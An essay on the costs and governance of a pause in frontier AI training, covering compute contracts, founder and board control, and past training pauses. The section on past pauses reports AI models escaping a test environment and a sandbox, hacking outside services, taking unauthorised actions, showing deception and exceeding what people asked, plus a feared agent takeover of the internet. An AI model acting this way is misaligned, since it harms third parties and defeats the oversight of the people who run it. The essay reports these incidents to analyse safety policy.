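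SpaceX does not publish a total for computing rent, but its quarterly report shows that one unnamed buyer of computing supplied 34.5% of the company's revenue. That share comes to $5.03 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Google's monthly payments ran from October, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), so they added little or nothing to SpaceX's rental income in the third quarter. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) says the two companies supply more than half of SpaceX's income, but that share is too high for the third quarter. Only two customers each supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue, according to 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*,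 and the second was probably the US government.

Under the original contract of May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since enlarged the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December 2026. Neither side can now give notice until the first fixed periods end in January and March 2027. With Google's $920 million, SpaceX would then collect about $4.0 billion a month. Its AI segment spent $5.5 billion a month on data centres and equipment in the third quarter, so even the full rent would not cover spending at that pace.

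xAI has not had to pause training to rent computing capacity to rivals. SpaceX said in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while leasing out other capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX had trouble using some of the leased capacity itself, because mismatched chips and slow connections made it hard to combine Colossus 1 with its other data centres. The existing rent therefore doesn't show what xAI would save by pausing, since only rent on the chips it now uses for training would count.

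That rent could be large. Anthropic's original rent was about $3,800 a month per chip, and Google pays about $8,400, possibly for newer chips. Suppose xAI paused alone for six months and rented out 100,000 training chips at the lower price. It would collect $2.3 billion before extra running costs. Apart from Anthropic's rent, the AI segment took in about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $10 billion a year. If the pause cost it a tenth of a year's sales, and half of that would have been profit, it would lose $0.5 billion. SpaceX would come out $1.8 billion ahead.

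Udinmwen reports Elon Musk's warning that renting out computing might be more profitable for SpaceX than developing new AI. That comparison doesn't count what xAI might later earn from a leading model, which is the reason to keep training, or how much renting out the chips would help xAI's competitors.

### If the tenant paused too

Anthropic could not quickly end its computing contract with SpaceX. If it began a six-month pause in December 2026 and gave notice as soon as it could, it would still owe SpaceX at least $12 billion for those months. It might also want to keep the chips to serve customers.

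After that, losing Anthropic's rent would hurt SpaceX badly. Gerut reported that SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter. Without that rent, and with the same costs, it would have had an operating loss of $2.2 billion.

SpaceX told American regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because frontier computing was in short supply (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Musk said in November that SpaceX would be glad to have the chips back if Anthropic left in 2027 (凤凰网, 2026, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*). He has since said that Anthropic wants 10 gigawatts more (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*), several times the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had running at the end of September. Musk has an interest in promoting SpaceX's shares, but the shortage is real, and SpaceX could probably replace one customer that paused alone.

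SpaceX would struggle to rent out xAI's idle chips if all the leading developers paused together. It could also lose rent from its existing customers. If Anthropic and Google gave up a third of the capacity they rent from SpaceX for six months, once their notice periods had ended, SpaceX would lose $8 billion. A coordinated pause could therefore cost SpaceX much more than a unilateral one, whereas companies usually lose more by pausing alone.

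SpaceX therefore does not fit neatly into either group. Starlink's profits still make it a diversified company, but its largest customer is a standalone lab. If the new rents make AI its most profitable segment, SpaceX will still count as diversified only if renting chips to other developers is treated as a separate business. A six-week pause would affect it little, but a long coordinated pause would expose it to much of the financial risk a lab faces, even if it had never trained a model.

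### Ownership compared with contract terms

xAI's recent history helps to separate the effects of ownership and contracts. When SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, xAI gained a parent with other income and could survive a longer pause. Its idle chips were worth no more than before. The leases that SpaceX signed in May and June showed what they could earn, and made it possible for a unilateral pause to bring in more than it cost.

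Over six months, Anthropic's contracts also matter more than its shareholders. Amazon has a far larger stake in Anthropic than SpaceX does, but Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX in 2027 and must pay Amazon until 2036. Anthropic's ownership is therefore a poor guide to the size of its unavoidable bills.

Contract terms predict the cost of a pause of several months better than ownership does. Ownership becomes more important in a pause of several years, when a lab could run out of cash and its suppliers would have to choose between forgiving its bills and forcing it to pay. Amazon might well forgive some of Anthropic's bills, since its stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice the minimum that Anthropic owes it. Oracle would have less reason to forgive OpenAI's, because it has no comparable stake in OpenAI.

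## Who can order a pause, and who can overrule it

Cash and contracts determine whether a developer can afford a pause, but choosing to pause also requires someone with the authority to stop training and nobody more powerful who would restart it. Meta could pay its bills through a six-month pause, but it won't take one unless Mark Zuckerberg wants to.

At all six developers, the chief executive could probably stop a training run without asking anyone. The developers differ in who could overrule or dismiss him afterwards, and in what their directors have to consider.

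| Developer | Who could order a pause | Who could reverse it | What directors must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Pichai or the board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | the company and its shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | in practice, nobody | the company and its shareholders |
| Microsoft | Nadella or the board | the board, which shareholders elect every year | the company and its shareholders |
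| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | in practice, nobody | the company and its shareholders |
| OpenAI | Altman or the board | the OpenAI Foundation, by replacing directors | only the mission, on safety and security |
| Anthropic | Amodei or the board | four of the seven directors | a balance of profit, people affected and public benefit |

### Founders who control the votes

Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive. According to Meta's proxy statement, he held about 61% of the votes in 2025, though he owned only about one in seven shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders therefore can't replace him.

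Meta's shareholders have objected to Zuckerberg's spending before without stopping it. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter asked Meta to limit its metaverse spending to $5 billion a year, and Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day after its next results. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs but kept the project. Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, lost $13.7 billion that year and $17.7 billion in 2024. If he believed in a pause as strongly as he believed in the metaverse, he could probably sustain it through similar opposition.

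Musk has comparable power at SpaceX. In October 2026, SpaceX had 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares. If each Class B share carries ten votes, as is usual, that class has 87% of the votes. Before the listing, SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission that Musk held about 79% of the votes, so he very probably still has a majority. In March 2023, he incorporated xAI and, later that month, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

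Google's founders, Page and Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2024. Pichai could order a pause, but they could elect directors who would replace him. Brin might well object, since in February 2025 he told staff working on Gemini that the final race to human-level AI was under way and recommended a 60-hour week. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if the two disagreed, other shareholders could decide the matter.

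### Microsoft's dispersed owners

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Each share carries one vote, and the largest shareholders, the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, each own less than 10%. A determined investor can therefore influence the company with a small stake. In 2013, Microsoft agreed to offer a board seat to ValueAct, an investment firm that owned less than 1% of its shares.

Nadella would have to persuade his board that a pause made sense, and keep persuading it if the shares fell. He could point out that Office can use other companies' models in the meantime. That argument would work for a short pause but be much less convincing after a year or two.

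### What directors owe shareholders

Directors of an ordinary American company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Judges rarely second-guess directors who decide honestly, on good information and without a conflict of interest. Directors who thought a new model might expose the company to lawsuits or tighter regulation could therefore defend a pause fairly easily.

Directors would have more trouble defending a pause if they admitted that it was bad for the company and good for everyone else. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should also protect the other investments its shareholders own. A Delaware court dismissed the case because directors' duty is to the value of their own company. On that reasoning, Meta's board could defend a pause that prevented a disaster for Meta, but not one that only protected its shareholders'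 other investments.

SpaceX is a Texas company, and its shareholders may find it harder to sue. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to give up profit. Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the company's stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law protects directors if they are informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve their decision. Either a costly pause or a decision to keep training could pass that test.

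Members of the public can't sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against public benefit, but shareholders in a listed one can if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An investor with $2 million in Anthropic is more likely to sue over a decision to pause than over a decision not to.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. xAI, which had that status in Nevada, dropped it in 2024 without an announcement. Anthropic would find that harder, because changing its structure requires substantial agreement among several groups (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

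### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI accepted a stricter duty in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Under conditions it agreed to with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not lost profit, when they decide questions of safety and security.

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. No outside body has such an explicit power at the other five developers. But the power covers only releases, so OpenAI could keep training a successor to a model it wasn't allowed to sell. To stop training, the Foundation might have to replace directors who disagreed.

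Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt that formal powers like these are effective. In November 2023, its non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors also pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

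An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Employees might react differently to a pause with a clear safety reason, especially since some have asked for a slowdown, but they would still own shares that could lose value.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic divides control between its seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The founders jointly own a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The trust owns a single Class T share, which it uses to choose directors.

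The trust directly elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and ordinary shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. Anthropic describes the trust as electing a majority of the board, but that majority depends on the seventh seat. The trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

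The trust's three directors need the seventh director's vote either to reverse a pause that Amodei orders or to impose one that he refuses. The trust can't replace the seventh director without the founders' consent, so the structure is better at protecting a pause the founders want than at imposing one they oppose.

An empty board seat would strengthen Amodei's position. Shortly before the listing, the rules let him, as chief executive, break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). One of the trust's board seats was vacant at the time.

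Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It is also unclear whether the directors would have to approve a major decision about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule requiring this.

In October 2026, the trust's members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

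Outside shareholders normally can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they could gain power if the founders split. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The public could then decide who fills three board seats. The share disappears if the group that owns it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amodei would therefore need to keep enough of his co-founders on his side during a long and expensive pause.

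### DeepMind inside Google

A lab inside a larger company has no shareholders of its own to satisfy, but its parent can change its leaders, budget and goals. DeepMind's founders knew this when they sold the company to Google in 2014, so they got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, but Google never publicly named the board's members.

DeepMind spent years trying to gain more independence from Google. Its leaders proposed a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that May. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Alphabet cancelled £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

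In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, led the combined unit, which now had to supply models for Google's products. DeepMind became more important to Google and less separate from it. In 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in an announcement Hassabis co-wrote.

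*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced another change that August. Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist and chairman of Google DeepMind, which no longer has its own chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

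This probably changed the tone of any argument about a pause more than its outcome. Hassabis already answered to Pichai and could not have kept a pause going if Pichai opposed it. But he was a famous founder whose resignation would have embarrassed Google, and he ran the teams that train the models. He can still advise Pichai to stop, but Kavukcuoglu now has to carry out the decision.

### How a parent shares out its money

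Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) explains that a headquarters, unlike a bank that has lent to two firms, can take money from one division and give it to another with better prospects, even if the manager who loses it objects. Stein called this "winner-picking". In his model, every manager wants a bigger budget, and investors limit the company's total budget because they can't tell which projects are good. Headquarters benefits from the success of the whole company, so it tries to put the money where it will earn most.

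Suppose a parent company has $20 billion to divide between an AI lab and a cloud business. The cloud business turns its first $10 billion into $13 billion and the next $10 billion into $12 billion. The lab normally turns $10 billion into $13 billion, but only into $11 billion while training is paused. After the pause, its products are behind, so it turns $10 billion into $11.5 billion.

| Invented example, total return in $ billion | Equal budgets | All the money to cloud |
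|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 26 | 25 |
| During the pause | 24 | 25 |
| After the pause | 24.5 | 25 |

The parent company moves the lab's money to the cloud business during the pause and doesn't move it back if it looks only at the next year's return. Alphabet would also make the pause cheaper for itself by giving DeepMind's idle chips to cloud customers, but that could leave DeepMind without enough chips to restart. A standalone lab has no other division that could take its chips.

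Companies don't always direct money to the divisions with the best opportunities. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found in *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?* (1998) that a division's investment depends partly on the cash that other divisions earn, but that divisions with better opportunities get no preference. A paused lab with a powerful chairman might keep its budget out of habit or loyalty.

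Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) examined what happens to investment in a company's other businesses when its main business has a bad year. The price of oil fell from $26.60 a barrel in December 1985 to $12.67 in April 1986. Lamont studied 26 companies that earned at least a quarter of their cash flow from oil, and 40 other businesses they owned whose prospects didn't depend on the oil price. He compared investment in each one with the median for its industry, to allow for other changes that year.

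The oil companies cut investment in these other businesses significantly more than other companies in the same industries did. The cuts fell mostly on businesses that had been spending more than they earned and so had needed money from the rest of the company. A frontier lab inside an advertising company is in a similar position, so if advertising revenue fell during a pause, the parent might cut the lab's budget for reasons unrelated to AI.

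Lamont studied only one shock and a small number of businesses, and some oil companies may have been wasting money on sidelines that deserved to shrink. Alphabet and Meta would probably protect AI longer than an oil company protected its unrelated businesses, because they regard AI as central to their future. Still, his result shows that a parent company that can afford to keep funding a lab won't necessarily do so.

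### Whether a lab with a mission would pause sooner

A standalone lab with a public mission might pause sooner than a diversified company, even though a pause would cost it more. Its directors can legally give up profit, and its leaders joined or founded it partly because they worried about AI. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, made a related point when he left to start a public benefit corporation in August 2026. Nolan reports that he said being outside a public company would let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

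The opposing view is that investors remove this difference once a lab lists its shares. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay interviewed, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. Axios expected some investors to value Anthropic's shares less because of its public benefit status, so the company would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

Anthropic prepared for some of that pressure by planning extra votes for its founders, to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, by Lichtenberg's count, worth almost $19 billion at the top of the price range Anthropic advertised before its listing. If the share price halved, each would lose more than $9 billion on paper. But they have promised to give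 away 80% of their holdings, so each founder's own loss would be closer to $2 billion.

A stock market listing leaves Anthropic's leaders free to pause, but it makes that choice more visible and more expensive. Their strategy restrains them more than shareholder votes do, because they have said they will slow down only if the industry does. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty to put safety first, but the company needs new money sooner. Each lab's mission makes a short unilateral pause somewhat more likely, but is much weaker evidence that the lab would accept a long one.

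The mission matters less in a coordinated pause, because no company would be losing customers to the others. Zuckerberg and Musk could each commit their companies alone. Pichai would need Page and Brin to agree, while Nadella, Altman and Amodei would need their boards not to object. These eight people could therefore largely decide whether the companies pause together, but either Zuckerberg or Musk could keep his own company out.

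## What happened when developers fell behind or held back

As far as outsiders know, no leading developer has stopped frontier training for six months, so the larger estimates of what a pause would cost are untested. The available evidence comes from stops of a few weeks, releases that developers held back, and longer periods when a company kept training but its models were worse than its rivals'.

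| Episode | Chosen? | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | yes | reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks | sales, smaller training runs |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | yes | riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | sales, other training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | yes | training and testing of its most capable models | sales |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | yes | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | sales of earlier models, work on GPT-6.2 Astra |
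| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | yes | pretraining of its next model | sales, other research |
| Meta, April 2025 to 2026 | no | nothing | training and sales |
| Google, 2023 and 2026 | no | nothing | training and sales |

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's rules committed it to pause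 development at that level.

During the pause, customers kept access to OpenAI's products and smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold when the company disclosed the pause on 18 August. Just over two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for a limited group of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

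OpenAI said that its new security work had caused great cost and delays, but it did not give a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.14% of OpenAI's adjusted loss for the quarter.

The new safeguards probably cost more, because OpenAI has to keep paying for them. It estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. If the monitored models used $500 million of computing a month, OpenAI would pay another $100 million every month after training resumed. So a developer that pauses to fix a safety problem may have permanently higher costs, although it arguably should have been paying them already.

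OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The company had a reason to emphasise this, because it was arguing for shared rules that would stop cautious labs from falling behind.

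On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

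OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model, and it then had nothing new to sell until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a better model would have raised sales by 3%, each month of delay cost OpenAI about $100 million in revenue. OpenAI probably reused some of the work on GPT-6.1 in GPT-6.2, so it may not have wasted much of the training.

OpenAI's revenue still rose by almost 50% in the third quarter, and in November the company was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from about $850 billion in the spring. But it had also launched GPT-6 Astra and cut prices in the third quarter, and most of its summer revenue came from models it had trained before the pauses. These figures show that investors would still fund a lab that had paused for a few weeks, but not how much faster OpenAI would have grown without the pauses.

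### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic paused some training at about the same time, after its own models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 1 September it had resumed most of this training.

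The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. This may have contributed to Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter, along with the weaker models and summer dip that Mowshowitz mentions. The pause in training is a less likely cause, because customers couldn't yet buy the models it affected.

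Outsiders learned of the pause only when Anthropic disclosed it. In mid-August, the company had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of its training was probably already on hold by then. Other developers could also have paused part of their training without outsiders knowing.

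### The delay from November to January

Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal to copy it. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

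Anthropic kept selling its existing Claude models, and the delay applied to pretraining rather than all of its research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Rojas reported that more than 100 technical employees moved from improving and running models to safety projects. Amodei said the delay had also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

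The immediate financial cost was probably small. The hypothetical lab would come out about $30 million ahead after pausing alone for six weeks, and Anthropic could use its idle training chips instead of expensive short-term computing. Anthropic also had plenty of cash.

Any larger cost would come later, because customers would notice the delay only when the finished model went on sale, probably well into 2027. Anthropic's results for late 2026 will therefore show little of what the delay cost. Before the model goes on sale, Anthropic might make up some of the time, or a rival might release a better model.

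### Whether Anthropic's steps are large enough

In his essay, Amodei defended the length of the delay, calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His point about competition is fair, since a lab with a three-month lead would give up half of it by waiting six weeks.

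Anthropic also adopted a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a government agency extend it.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then give humanity 84 more days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car.

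The 84-day figure is generous to Anthropic, as Häggström acknowledges, because he assumes that research stops during the wait. Anthropic can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, researchers using the old model do in 14 days what would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 2.3 days.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 60-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
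|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Over six generations, the 14-day wait would delay research by two weeks if each model made research 20% faster, and by six weeks if each doubled its speed. The Straits Times reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That figure compares progress with and without AI help, so the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller.

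The waiting period therefore costs Anthropic very little, so the company can easily adopt it alone, but it also does little to slow development. It could still help if Anthropic spends those two weeks testing the new model before letting it work on a successor. Amodei describes it as an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. Amodei disagrees that stopping would help, partly because he thinks it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. They also judge the steps by different standards, since six weeks can be a large part of a lab's lead but far too short to solve the safety problems Häggström worries about.

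Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted a more predictable approach. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he said developers need pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Verified pacing would also be closer to a coordinated pause, which costs each developer less than pausing alone.

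### The share price on the day

Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day it disclosed the delay, but the delay may not have caused the rise. The shares had already risen more than 10% within days, before Amodei published his essay, from below $83 at some point the week before to an implied close of around $91.50 on the previous trading day.

Even if investors had been perfectly informed, the share price would probably have moved too little for anyone to notice. If a six-month delay in profits lowers what an investor would pay by 5.5%, a six-week delay should lower it by only about 1.3%. That is $13 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, but it is small for a newly listed share that can rise 8% in a morning.

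Anthropic's shares did not fall sharply that day, which suggests the market did not expect every deliberate delay to make the company permanently lose its place at the frontier. Investors may have accepted this delay because it was short and Anthropic had given a date for restarting, so they could react very differently to a pause without an end date.

### An earlier delay at Anthropic

The commercial effects of these recent delays will take years to appear, but an older delay has a longer record. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known AI company. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

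A lab can evidently recover from giving up an early lead. Anthropic probably gave up a chance to lead the consumer market, where it has remained weaker than OpenAI, but it built a business selling to companies and software developers. By the third quarter of 2026 it reported more revenue than OpenAI, although the two count some sales differently.

A similar choice would be riskier now. In 2022, Anthropic had almost no customers to lose and no long-term computing contracts close to the size of today's. It also continued its research while holding back the release, so its researchers didn't have to catch up.

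### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, but many developers found them disappointing, and Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It released its first Muse model a year later and launched Muse Wonder, its first frontier model by Zuckerberg's account, in the third quarter of 2026. Meta was therefore behind the leaders for well over a year.

Meta's revenue still rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and its operating income rose by 20%, to $83.3 billion. Its advertising depends on its recommendation models, which kept improving. A standalone lab with uncompetitive models would have struggled to match those results.

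Meta spent heavily to catch up. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. Meta's capital expenditure rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, its debt roughly doubled, and its free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion to $43.6 billion.

Meta fell behind while still training, which is different from pausing. Its costs rose, whereas a company that pauses saves some of its training costs. Meta's researchers kept working on new models throughout, and investors could hope that the next one would succeed. A paused company would have to persuade investors that it could restart successfully.

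The gap is more useful as evidence about customers, who see only how good a chatbot's answers are, whether its developer has paused training or its latest training run has failed. Meta's experience suggests that a diversified company can offer a weaker model for a year without much damage to its other businesses, at least when they don't depend on that model. It is not evidence of what idle chips would cost, because Meta had no reason to leave any idle.

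Meta's share price is a poor measure of what the gap cost the company. Llama 4 came out three days after President Trump announced large tariffs, when share prices were falling around the world. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell by about 11% in a day even though quarterly revenue had risen by 26%. Investors were reacting mainly to Meta's plans for even higher spending, which a pause might have reduced.

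### Google behind its rivals

Google also fell behind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It rushed out a chatbot called Bard, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value on the day reporters noticed a factual error in a Bard advertisement. Google didn't announce Gemini, its answer to OpenAI's best model, until December 2023.

Alphabet's search revenue still grew by 8% in 2023, and its operating income by 13%. Search revenue growth rose from 2% in the first quarter to 13% in the last as the advertising market recovered. Alphabet's shares rose by more than 50% over the year, so the $100 billion loss was a poor forecast of the cost of being late.

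Falling a year behind might hurt Google more now than it did then, because many more people already use a good alternative to Search. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about eight times as many two years later. Early chatbots also had trouble giving current prices and news, which people now ask them for.

Google's Gemini models were late again in 2026. In the third quarter, Cloud revenue doubled, but search revenue grew more slowly than before. The late models may have contributed to that slowdown, and so may Google's own written answers to searches. Cloud's growth is weak evidence about Gemini, because Google also rents out computers and sells Claude through Cloud.

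### Labs with less to fall back on

Falling behind has been much harder on small standalone labs. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a personal assistant, which never attracted enough paying customers. Nine months later, Microsoft hired most of its staff and two of its founders, including Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft also paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection stopped competing to build the best consumer assistant.

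Inflection had released a new model less than two weeks before Microsoft hired most of its staff, so a lack of technical progress doesn't fully explain the departures. Inflection had little income to pay for its next model, and Microsoft could offer the researchers more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are now far less vulnerable because each has billions of dollars in monthly revenue.

OpenAI treated even a short lag as an emergency. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed users, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put off work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT. Google had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier, but it could pay for its response with advertising profits, whereas OpenAI was postponing a source of income it badly needed. Investors still backed OpenAI, which closed its $122 billion funding round within a few months.

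### What developers said and what they did

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, as companies, endorsed the letter within hours.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of progress. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal together in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

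He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, which was also the cheapest because evaluators can work inside a company without stopping any training. The November delay went further, because Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its rivals.

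The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said they supported the September essay. OpenAI then made some costly decisions, including shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

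Diversified companies have made fewer visible sacrifices. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have announced any delay of their own by early December 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Google, Meta and SpaceX were among six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Microsoft was not one of the six. Hiring auditors does not pause training, though they could eventually help to verify a pause.

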